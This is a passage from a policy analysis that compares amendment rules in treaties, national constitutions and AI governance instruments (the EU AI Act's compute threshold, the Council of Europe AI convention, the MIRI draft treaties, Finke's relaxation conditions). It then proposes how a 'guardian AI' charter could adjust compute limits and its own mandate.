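| Hard veto | 33.8% | 0.87 | 8 |
| Soft veto | 20.4% | 0.62 | 13 |
| Soft majority | 39.3% | 2.75 | 38 |
| Hard majority | 6.1% | 1.40 | 30 |

States amended soft-veto treaties less often than hard-veto ones, and hard-majority treaties about half as often as soft-majority ones, so the averages in the table do not rise steadily as vetoes weaken. Bélanger and Morin explain the lower rate for hard-majority treaties by arguing that a majority may hesitate to force a reluctant state to choose between obeying and leaving if it needs that state's cooperation.

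Sixteen hard-majority procedures go further and could bind a state that had never consented and did not want to leave. Most cover minor matters, but a few allow important changes. The African Nuclear-Weapons-Free Zone Treaty, for example, requires a two-thirds vote and ratification by a simple majority. According to Bélanger and Morin, states had not amended any of the few treaties that allow important changes this way.

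### Treaties among unequal states

Bélanger and Morin also compared treaties by how unequal their members were. They took the richest member's share of the members' combined economic output and subtracted the share it would have if all members produced the same amount. For example, if the richest of five members produces 60 per cent of the total, the score is 0.60 minus 0.20, or 0.40. The median score was 0.30 for treaties without amendment rules and 0.23 for treaties with them.

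When unequal states did write rules, they were more likely to protect each state's consent. A quarter of hard-veto treaties scored above 0.51, while the cutoff for the top quarter of each other type was 0.30 or lower. Treaties that included the United States or Russia also used hard vetoes more often. China's treaties more often used soft majorities, partly because China had joined fewer small agreements.

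The likely reason is that a powerful state does well in an open renegotiation, where others need its agreement, and gains little from a procedure that gives it one vote. The great powers' conduct at San Francisco in 1945 fits this explanation. The statistics are weaker evidence than they look, because small treaties more often use vetoes regardless of who their members are, and Bélanger and Morin did not separate the effect of size from that of inequality. They present the link as a hypothesis for others to test. If it is right, the leading AI powers would probably resist a majority rule in a guardian AI charter most strongly when their lead was greatest.

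### What prompts states to change a treaty

*Checking for Updates* (Laurens, Hollway and Morin, 2023) examines whether and when states change their treaties. It tracks 371 environmental treaties signed between 1945 and 2015, and counts both amendments and protocols, which are further agreements attached to an original treaty. By the end of 2015, states had changed 141 of the treaties, or 38 per cent, at least once.

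Their theory is that governments change a treaty after learning something they did not know when they negotiated it. If many signatories fail to ratify, the others learn that the terms are unattractive. New members may bring different interests. Ten countries founded the whaling convention in 1946 to keep hunting sustainable. By 1982 it had 37 members, many of them opposed to whaling, and they set commercial catch limits to zero.

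To test the theory, Laurens and colleagues used event history analysis, a statistical method that estimates how long it takes for something to happen. They measured the time from a treaty's signature, or from its latest change, to the next change. They reported the results as hazard ratios, where a ratio of 2 means changes come at twice the rate, other measured factors being equal.

| Factor | Hazard ratio, all changes | Hazard ratio, amendments only |
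|---|---|---|
| No original signatory has ratified, compared with all of them | 26 to 42 | 67 |
| More states have joined since signature (per unit on a logarithmic scale) | 1.4 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| The treaty has a clause on amendments or additions | About 2 | 5.2 |
| The treaty sets up regular meetings of governments | No clear effect | 4.6 |
| The treaty provides for advice from outside experts or the public | No clear effect | 0.4 |

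The ratios for ratification are so large because they compare two extremes. On the same estimates, if the share of signatories that have not ratified rises by ten percentage points, the rate of treaty change increases by roughly 40 per cent, which is still substantial and supports the theory that dissatisfaction prompts revision. China and India, for example, at first stayed out of the Montreal Protocol because it offered developing countries too little help, and their refusal to join contributed to the creation of the Multilateral Fund.

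Laurens and colleagues estimate that an amendment clause multiplies the rate of amendment by about five, though they found no clear effect on protocols. The simple averages showed a larger gap, with states amending treaties that had amendment rules about 14 times as often as those without. The two studies used different samples and measures, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the lower estimate suggests that other differences between the treaties explain much of the original gap.

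Regular meetings seem to help treaties change about as much as an amendment clause does. Their effect disappears when the model combines all changes, probably because the treaty with the most changes, on pollution from ships, has no such meetings of its own. The result for outside advice is less reliable because it did not hold up in other versions of the analysis.

Laurens and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions that lead drafters to design an adaptable treaty may also lead governments to change it later. To address this, they controlled for each treaty's subject, its number of signatories and how differently those states voted at the UN. These controls reduce the problem but cannot rule out unmeasured causes. The study also leaves out informal change. For example, parties to a 1996 convention on sea turtles in the Americas have never amended it but have added to it through many resolutions.

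### The debate over national constitutions

Scholars of national constitutions have debated this question for longer. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) identified 792 new constitutions in independent states since 1789. Countries had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82. According to their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, only half last more than 19 years.

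They found that a flexible amendment procedure helps a constitution survive. A ruler who wants more power than the constitution allows can respect its limits, change them by amendment or favourable interpretation, or discard the document. The easier the constitution is to amend, the less reason the ruler has to discard it. They also recognised that an easy procedure may tempt a ruler to exceed the limits.

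Flexibility is hard to measure, however. According to *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, a book chapter by the political scientist Tsebelis, the measure of flexibility behind this finding combined the written amendment procedure with how often countries had amended their constitutions. The finding may therefore partly show that constitutions last longer when people amend them, whatever the written rule.

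In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, Ginsburg and Melton (2014) separated the effect of the written amendment rule from that of what they called a country's "amendment culture", its shared attitudes about whether amending the constitution is desirable. They had no surveys of these attitudes, so they used the rate at which the country had amended its previous constitution as a proxy. Across 790 constitutions, this rate predicted amendments better than the written rule did. Features of the rule had no statistically significant effect, and higher voting thresholds were associated with slightly more amendments.

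Contiades and Fotiadou (2016), in *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, agree that context matters but doubt that a single number can measure culture. Their example is Greece, which requires a general election between the two parliamentary stages of an amendment so that voters have a say. Neither the text of the rule nor a count of past amendments could show that, in practice, Greeks vote on other issues and distrust between the parties is the main obstacle to change.

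Tsebelis's *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* raises a more damaging objection. Most of the democracies it examines kept an equally strict amendment rule when they adopted a new constitution, so if a country amended both constitutions often, the cause may be the rule they shared. Tsebelis also created artificial data in which features of the rule had known effects, and ran the same kind of analysis on it. The analysis exaggerated the importance of the past amendment rate and hid the effects of the rule.

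Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, avoided this problem by using survey measures of national culture. They found more amendments in individualistic societies and in those more comfortable with uncertainty. Tsebelis replied that individualism should affect taxes more directly than constitutions, but that more individualistic democracies collect more income tax, not less.

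In a study of 103 democracies, Tsebelis scored each constitution by how many bodies must approve an amendment and by what majorities, and asked experts to rate how important each amendment was. Countries with strict rules rarely amended their constitutions. Countries with loose rules varied widely, because politicians who can easily make changes do not always want to. The pattern was clearest for important amendments. For amendments of all kinds, it was no longer statistically significant when the analysis covered only the 72 most democratic countries.

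The wider literature is also divided. *Social Capital Institutional Rules and Constitutional Amendment Rates* (Blake and colleagues, 2023) lists six studies that found strict rules reduced the number of amendments and four that found no such effect.

Tsebelis's account explains more of the evidence than either extreme, and it also fits some treaties. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, has an easy amendment rule, but its parties have never used it. Constitutions and treaties are only partly comparable, because a national amendment binds the whole country once its institutions approve it, whereas many treaties let each government decide whether to accept an amendment.

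### The three regimes in the typology

Bélanger and Morin's survey does not cover the UN Charter or the IAEA Statute, but both fit its definition of the hard-majority type, as do the Montreal Protocol's adjustments. All three procedures let a majority bind the states that voted against a change, but their records are very different. The Charter has not changed since 1973, two IAEA amendments have been pending since 1999, and the Montreal Protocol's parties have completed seven rounds of adjustments, most of which took effect within a year.

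The typology does not capture this difference, partly because it does not separate vetoes held by named states from the general rule. Bélanger and Morin classify the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as a hard majority, although its original parties can veto amendments. The UN Charter has the same structure, with a hard majority for 188 members and a hard veto for the other five. The IAEA Statute gives no named state a veto, however, so such vetoes cannot explain the IAEA's record.

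The typology also groups procedures that need no ratification with those that need it from most members. The need for ratification is the main legal difference between a Montreal adjustment and an IAEA amendment, and it probably explains much of the difference in speed. The best evidence is still the gap between the adjustments and amendments that the ozone parties adopted at the same meetings. Comparing two rules in one treaty avoids many of the problems of the large surveys, because the members and the general subject are the same.

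The effect of subject matter is harder to separate from the effect of the rule. More than half of the procedures that apply only to annexes are soft majorities, so the high average for soft majorities may partly reflect lists and technical standards that need frequent updating under any rule. The ozone parties use adjustments for quantities and dates, on which they can compromise by a few per cent or a few years. The amendments to the Charter and the Statute have mostly concerned seats on governing bodies, where one state's gain is often another's loss. No one knows whether a rule like Article 2(9) could settle a dispute over seats, because the ozone parties have never used it to decide who governs. When they changed their own voting rule in 1990, they had to use an amendment rather than an adjustment.

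## How AI treaties, laws and drafts provide for their own amendment

Many drafters of AI rules want to limit the computing power used to train a model, but any such limit goes out of date as developers learn to do more with the same power. Much like the ozone negotiators, they therefore need a quick way to change the limit and a safer way to change who controls it. Their solutions are the closest existing models for a guardian AI charter, although most are only drafts.

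### The EU AI Act's computing threshold

The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs.

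The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, directs the Commission to change this threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The Commission, the EU's executive, does so by a delegated act, a rule made under a power that the legislature has lent it. The procedure has three steps:

1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts the new threshold.
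2. The European Parliament and the Council, in which the member states' governments vote, have three months to object. Either can extend the period by another three months, as the annotated text *Article 97 exercise of the delegation* confirms.
3. If neither objects, the new threshold becomes law in all 27 member states.

Silence therefore counts as consent, as it does under the safety-at-sea convention, but no single government can block the change or opt out of it. An objection requires a majority of all members of the Parliament (361 of 720) or a qualified majority in the Council.

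The legislature also limited the power to five years from 1 August 2024. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XI*, it renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the term ends. Either institution can also revoke it at any time.

The Commission had not changed the threshold by July 2026, despite wide support for a change. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also favoured a revision. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers'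 outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

The 10²⁵ FLOP figure is now far below what leading models require. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised an American proposal that uses the same figure, which he put at about a hundredth of the leading models' requirement, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

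Meanwhile, the EU amended the Act itself through its full legislative procedure. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025. The resulting regulation is dated 8 July 2026 (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The EU therefore completed the supposedly slow procedure in less than eight months without having used the quick one. This fits Tsebelis's finding that loose amendment rules allow constitutions to change but do not make politicians want to change them.

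The delay has done limited harm because the threshold is too low, so it covers too many models. This costs developers money but does not let a dangerous system escape regulation. The Commission can also designate individual risky models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. A threshold that had become too high would better test whether the Commission can act in time.

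### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention, open for signature since September 2024, commits parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Under Article 28 of the convention, any party can propose an amendment, as can the Conference of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body. The Committee considers the Conference's opinion and then decides whether to approve the amendment. The amendment takes effect about three months after every party has accepted it.

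In Bélanger and Morin's terms, this is a hard veto. Countries from outside Europe, such as Canada and Japan, have signed the convention but have no vote in the Committee of Ministers, so the veto is their main protection against changes they dislike. The veto also worsens a problem the IAEA has, where the number of acceptances needed rises as membership grows, because every new party would raise that number by one.

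Nobody has tested the rule. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopaedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but does not count towards those three because it is not a Council of Europe member. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later, by the Council of Europe's count. That June, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed the EU's ratification but no date of entry into force.

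The strict rule may cause few problems for the convention, which consists of general principles that parties carry out through their own laws and so has no computing threshold to go out of date.

### Two drafts of a ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, has produced two drafts of a much more ambitious agreement. The first, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters stress that they are not policymakers and offer it as an illustration. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

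Both would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. They differ mainly in who governs the agreement and who can change it.

| | Book's draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China; others may join |
| Changing a computing threshold | Technical staff propose the change and a majority of the council approves it | A technical body makes the change, subject to each council member's veto |
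| Emergency change | The Director-General alone, for 30 days | The Director-General alone, for 30 days |
| Amending the articles | Acceptance by all parties; if the council recommends the change, no rejection within 90 days | Consensus of the council |
| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | 12 months' notice |

### The book's draft: unanimity with a silence rule

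Under Article XIV of the book's draft, any party may propose an amendment. At least a third of the parties must support considering it, and every party must then accept it. If the Executive Council recommends the amendment, it counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. In a treaty with 190 parties, 64 would have to support considering an amendment, and any one party could then defeat it.

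Under the silence rule, governments that never respond would no longer delay a change, as they have with the IAEA's amendments. But tacit acceptance works badly when amendments need unanimity. The seven governments that provisionally rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations exempted only themselves. Under the book's draft, one such rejection would stop an amendment for all parties. Governments would also have 90 days instead of ten months to obtain their parliaments' approval.

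Thresholds, definitions and verification methods are much easier to change than the text. The Executive Council can approve new ones by a simple majority of members present and voting. Eight votes are enough if all 15 members vote, and six could be enough if only the quorum of ten attends. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto.

Six votes, a small majority, could therefore raise the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, which would permit models as large as today's leading ones and remove most of the ban's effect. The draft requires a unanimous amendment for any "fundamental revision" of an article's purpose, and such a large increase might count as one. But parties that disputed whether the change was merely technical would have to take the dispute to the council, which had approved the change.

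### The November 2025 paper: amendment by two powers

Scher and colleagues give the United States and China control over both kinds of change. Their Executive Council begins with these two members and can act only by consensus. An amendment takes effect as soon as both agree. The two must send the text to the other parties with an explanation. Those parties can suggest amendments but don't vote on or ratify them. Since the agreement aims for worldwide membership, two governments could rewrite the obligations of nearly every country.

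The paper's commentary describes major revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties". That description fits the book's draft better than the paper's own text, which initially requires the support of only two parties.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement by arguing that an agreement can respond faster if fewer states have to approve each change, and that no limit on AI would work without the two countries that lead its development. They also expect the consensus rule to resist short-term pressure to loosen the limits, because a government that gave in to its own industry would still have to persuade its rival.

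This last argument is only partly convincing. The consensus rule makes the threshold hard to change, but a fixed threshold offers less protection as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to become more capable, perhaps much more, before an agreement takes effect. They also accept that some progress might continue under the ban on research into better methods. Keeping the risk constant would then mean lowering the threshold from time to time. Either country could veto a reduction, which would in effect loosen the limit on training.

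The council can admit more members, but each would receive the same veto. The founders would have reason to keep the council small, to protect their own influence and to keep decisions possible.

A party outside the council cannot block an amendment or opt out of it. It may leave after 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but during those months it must give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making such chips. After leaving, it can still face sanctions, sabotage and military strikes if other states have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. The book's draft has the same exit terms but lets every party veto amendments, so parties have less need to leave.

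### Emergency changes by one official

In both drafts, when inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General alone can change the training thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors monitor, and the boundaries of banned research. The change takes effect immediately and lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A majority of the council can keep it in force under the book's draft, but under the paper's draft either the United States or China can let it lapse.

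No official of the UN, the IAEA or the Montreal Protocol can change a binding limit in this way, and Scher and colleagues cite no precedent for it. The case for the power is that a discovery could make an existing threshold unsafe within days, while even a Montreal adjustment takes more than a year to become binding after it is proposed.

The 30-day limit reduces the risk of abuse, but the drafts allow the Director-General to loosen the rules as well as tighten them. A Director-General could raise a threshold by arguing that a country needed a larger model for its defence. A data centre with 100,000 leading chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a few days, and the model would still exist after the emergency rule lapsed. The drafts also do not specify whether the Director-General can reissue a change after it lapses, so a temporary power might become permanent.

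### Where the clauses come from

Scher and colleagues name the treaties behind many of their provisions. The wording of the book's draft shows that it also adapts the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for technical changes.

| Clause | Likely model | What the drafts changed |
|---|---|---|
| A third of parties must support considering an amendment (book) | Chemical Weapons Convention, amendments | No separate amendment conference |
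| Approval unless a party rejects within 90 days (book) | Chemical Weapons Convention, technical changes | Applies to the treaty's articles |
| A 24-hour search for consensus before a vote (book) | Chemical Weapons Convention, conference of all parties | Simple majority instead of two-thirds |
| Five reserved and ten elected council seats (book) | UN Security Council | No veto |
| Regular review conferences (both) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Every three years instead of five |
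| Withdrawal after "extraordinary events" (both) | NPT and Chemical Weapons Convention | 12 months' notice instead of about three, and surrender of chips |

The book's draft changes the 90-day rule more than any other rule it borrows. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an objection within 90 days, such as Russia's to the Novichok listing, only sends a technical change to a vote of all the parties. The book's draft keeps the deadline but drops the vote, so one objection blocks the change unless the objector withdraws it.

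Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council with the Board of Governors, which they attribute to the NPT although it belongs to the IAEA. The resemblance is slight, because the Board decides by voting and cannot amend the Statute. The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which Scher and colleagues cite for their verification methods, are a closer model. But those treaties gave two powers control over their own obligations, whereas the Executive Council would also control every other party's.

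The paper treats the NPT as evidence that states can adapt a treaty through review conferences without amending it. That evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, since most of those conferences ended without a substantive agreement. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and they think even three years may be too long. In their version, however, the conference can only discuss the agreement, and the two council members would still have to make any change themselves.

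They also mention another way to repair weaknesses, which is to write new treaties, as the parties to the Outer Space Treaty have done instead of amending it. This would let states outside the council initiate changes, which the amendment clause does not allow, although a new treaty without the United States and China would achieve little.

### Conditions for relaxing the limits

Most proposals to restrict AI assume that governments will one day relax the restrictions. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers what should have to be true before they do, and calls this a relaxation condition. Finke assumes an agreement between the NATO states and China that caps the computing power used in training. Meeting the condition would raise the cap, probably in several stages. Raising it far enough would in effect end the agreement.

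Existing treaties offer little guidance. Finke surveyed nuclear, naval, biological and environmental agreements and found none that defines the success that would bring it to an end. Their exit clauses mainly deal with states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose:

- The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 bound its five parties for about 14 years. After that, notice from any one of them would end it for all, and Japan gave notice as soon as it could.
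- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no time limit but allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events". The United States used that clause to leave in 2002.
- New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, had a ten-year term with an extension of up to five years. The two governments extended it only days before it would have expired in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026.

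Finke judges possible conditions for an AI agreement by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks whether AI development has become safe, even when companies try to satisfy it artificially. Verifiability is how clearly everyone can see that the parties have met it. Sovereignty is how much freedom it leaves each state, and precedent is how well similar conditions have worked before. Finke would give accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty.

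| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparing for advanced AI | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

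Only progress in preparation, which includes safety research and society's ability to withstand disruption, scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to write a test for it. Finke cites an experiment in which people spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system answer ten harmful requests, and no one got it to answer all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

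The other conditions would be easier to manipulate. A state or company that wanted to keep the limits could stage an AI incident. If the agreement lasted until a global AI project included a particular country, that country could keep the agreement in force by staying out.

Nobody yet knows how to write a good condition for relaxing the limits, so Finke recommends putting the limits in force first and settling the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would draft conditions that address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would then have to agree on these conditions. If they did not, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end. The idea comes from the ozone regime, in which states first committed to research in the 1985 Vienna Convention and agreed on binding limits two years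 later. Finke reverses that order because AI advances too quickly to leave it unrestricted during the research.

Finke's plan differs from MIRI's mainly in what happens if governments cannot agree. Both MIRI drafts keep the limits in place, whereas Finke's plan lets them expire, so a government that wanted to resume development would only have to reject both the proposed conditions and the extension. Finke acknowledges that developers who expect the limits to lapse could use the waiting period to prepare, and that the deadline would attract lobbying. Finke suggests, as a possible remedy, naming a smaller group of signatories whose agreement would be enough, but this would not help if the government that wanted the limits to lapse belonged to that group.

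An expiry date might persuade more governments to sign. A state that is unsure about the danger, or expects large economic gains from AI, may accept a five-year restriction but refuse one that its rivals could keep in force indefinitely. The risk is that the treaty expires with no successor in place, as New START did.

Finke also proposes a notice period for withdrawal of four months, compared with MIRI's 12. Finke is concerned that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so the parties would need to be free to respond within that time. Scher and colleagues are more worried about the state that leaves, and 12 months gives inspectors time to remove its chips. If no outside country could realistically catch up, Finke would include no withdrawal clause.

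### Other drafts and official proposals

Finke finds that earlier writers paid little attention to how an agreement would be weakened or ended because they concentrated on the restrictions. The proposals Finke cites include Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's global cap on computing power (2023) and Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten's conditional AI safety treaty (2025).

Governments have not progressed as far as the researchers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in 2026 Finland and Norway led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed the initiative, and the EU supports it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board and that the EU has renewed its efforts to negotiate a global pact on AI. None of these initiatives seems to have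 produced a public text with an amendment clause.

The Trump administration opposes international regulation of AI, so the two-power council in MIRI's paper currently lacks one of its founding members. European officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections will make Washington more willing to negotiate, but Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, expects this to take time.

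## What a guardian AI charter could borrow and where the precedents fail

Like the AI treaty drafts, a guardian AI charter would need one rule for amending technical limits and another for amending the agreement itself. But some of the treaty rules would work differently in such a charter, or not work at all. Nobody has amended a guardian's mandate, so every judgement about how to do it is an inference from how these rules have worked among states.

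### Lowering a limit under three procedures

Suppose a global AI authority has 193 members, as many as the UN, and its guardian stops every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers then discover a method that makes models dangerous with a tenth of that compute, so the authority wants to lower the limit to 10²⁴ FLOP.

If the charter copied the UN Charter's Article 108, the change would need 129 ratifications, including one from each permanent member. If it copied the IAEA's Article XVIII, the change would need 129 acceptances, but no state would have a veto. The change would need no ratification if the charter copied the Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure.

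Computing power would keep growing in the meantime. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, which Josh You wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow by a factor of 2.5 to the power of *m*/12 during a delay of *m* months.

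| Procedure | Precedent | Delay | Growth in quarterly sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 108 | 1963 amendments | 20½ months from adoption | 4.8-fold |
| Article XVIII | 1961 amendment, the fastest | 16 months from adoption | 3.4-fold |
| Article XVIII | 1984 amendment, the slowest completed | 63 months from adoption | About 120-fold |
| Article XVIII | 1999 amendment to the Board | Still pending after 27 years | No meaningful figure |
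| Montreal adjustment | London, 1990 | 8 months from adoption | 1.8-fold |
| Montreal adjustment | Typical case | 14 months from proposal | 2.9-fold |

The guardian would have to enforce the old limit throughout the delay. Suppose the chips sold in one quarter could complete 100 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP when the authority adopted the change. The chips sold in a quarter could complete about 180 such runs eight months later, and about 480 after 20½ months. More developers could therefore train the models that the authority had judged too dangerous. They would also have a reason to hurry, knowing that a lower limit was coming.

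These figures are a rough guide. Epoch AI estimates that growth was roughly sixfold in 2023. It may still be slowing, although the evidence for a slowdown is not statistically significant. A worldwide limit on training would probably also reduce demand for chips. But raw computing power can understate how fast AI is spreading. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If the guardian also limited the running of agents, a 14-month delay would allow almost sixfold growth at that pace.

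Two six-month waits make up most of the 14 months a Montreal adjustment takes. Governments use the second wait to write national regulations, which would be unnecessary if the guardian enforced the limit itself. The authority could probably keep the voting rule and cut the waits to 60 days before the vote and 30 days after it. Quarterly sales would grow by about 26 per cent in those three months. The drawback is that small governments would have less time to study the proposal.

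### Widening the guardian's purpose

Suppose the members want the guardian to prevent engineered pandemics as well as dangerous AI. A Montreal-style vote could add this purpose as quickly as it lowered the limit, but a mistake would be much harder to undo. If a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP proves too strict, the members can raise it again, and developers will have lost some time. To prevent pandemics, the guardian would need access to laboratories, medical records and perhaps people's homes. A majority that directed those powers could use them against any members that wanted to repeal them.

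Expert advice is also less useful for this decision, because experts cannot tell governments how much privacy to give up for protection against disease. They can, however, study how much computation a dangerous model needs, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows yet.

A new purpose is also harder to express as a rule that a machine can check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposal to attach a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had computed, or block forbidden computations, such as training a model above a computing threshold if the model had not passed safety checks. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a program on the chip could decide whether a computation is dangerous, because misuse often depends on what people do with the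 results. A guardian with a new purpose would have to make many judgements of that kind, and the members could not check them against a numerical limit.

There is still a case for speed, because a guardian not permitted to act in biology might detect an engineered virus and have to let it spread while governments ratified an amendment. In such an emergency, the authority could approve one action for a fixed period. The charter would have to limit renewals, or repeated emergency approvals could in practice give the guardian a new purpose.

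### Adjustment within bounds

Changing a number can also change the guardian's purpose. If the authority lowered the limit to 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one gaming graphics card can perform in a day, the guardian would be policing ordinary computing. The Montreal Protocol has no safeguard against this, because its parties can adjust a limit to zero. A guardian charter could set upper and lower bounds, let the authority move the limit between them by vote, and require a full amendment to move it outside them.

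The main objection is that the bounds would go out of date. If better methods each year halved the computation needed to build a dangerous model, a tenfold range would last little more than three years. The charter could instead cap the size of each year's change, but halving the limit every year for a decade would still divide it by 1,024. The charter would probably need both a maximum annual change and a fixed floor to protect ordinary computing.

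Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar floor for chips. Their "baseline ruleset", which they compare to a bill of rights, would allow small computations whatever the current rules were. They also consider a ratchet, under which rules could only become more permissive. The ratchet would be easy to build, because users could decline any update that gave them less freedom, and it would protect them from abusive new rules. But it would make the reduction from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ impossible, and nobody could force users to install security repairs. General restrictions on future rules, such as a ban on favouring particular states, would be harder to build. Aarne and Petrie do not know how to express that ban in precise technical terms, so numerical bounds may be the only restrictions that a machine could enforce reliably.

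They also question whether a fixed limit is the right aim. Better training methods make small models more capable, but they improve large models too. Developers with the most computing power are therefore likely to stay ahead, and could use their models to defend against the rest. That argument is weaker under a guardian that caps everyone, because no developer could legally stay ahead and the guardian would have to provide the defence itself.

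Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the charter could also make raising the limit harder than lowering it, because a model trained under a higher limit would still exist after the members lowered the limit again. The disadvantage is that an unnecessary limit might last longer.

### Vetoes and double majorities

A state that hosts the guardian's computers could try to seize them or cut off their electricity. Host states would therefore probably demand a veto over amendments, as the great powers did in 1945, and granting one might secure their cooperation.

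A veto would also give lasting control to very few governments. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. If the guardian ran where most of the chips are, one or two states could hold the veto and keep it by refusing to let the system move.

Aarne and Petrie see both a benefit and a drawback in vetoes over chip rules. In their simplest design, a small group of major states or blocs, called approvers, must all sign each update. Smaller states could share one approver. Requiring every signature ensures that rules respond to a real consensus about danger, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks determine how much risk the whole system accepts.

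They also identify a danger that ordinary treaties do not have. A state that found a way around the controls on its own chips could veto the repair and become the only state free of the rules. A guardian charter should probably give no state a veto over security repairs, so members would have to inspect each repair in case it concealed a change to the rules. A veto for a state that hosts the machines would be easier to justify if it covered only those on its territory and ended when the state stopped hosting them.

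A double majority can give large AI powers some protection without giving each of them a veto. The charter could divide members into those with a lot of AI computing power and the rest, and require a majority of each group to approve an amendment. If 20 states had enough computing power to qualify for the first group, 11 of them would have to agree, but if only the United States and China qualified, both would have to agree and each would have a veto.

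Weighting votes by computing power, much as the original Montreal Protocol weighted them by consumption, would be even more unequal, because the United States could block any change alone. A double majority that counts states seems safer, with states moving between groups under a measurable test as their computing power changes. Companies might still move data centres to friendly countries to influence the balance.

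Large states may not accept even this. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could, for example, slow down a type of chip used mainly in one country to force that country to share its technology. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, which would take 65 of 193 votes under a two-thirds rule. But they think states might accept majority rule if they were uncertain which of them it would constrain. That is a reason to agree on the voting rule early, before one country has a secure lead.

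### Deadlines, defaults and silence

A fixed number of ratifications with a deadline suits a change of purpose better than a change to the limit. Governments would have to consent explicitly, but an amendment could not stay pending for decades. Fixing the number at 129 would make little difference if the authority had 193 members, because it could hardly grow, but fixing the number would matter more if the authority began with 60 members and more were expected to join.

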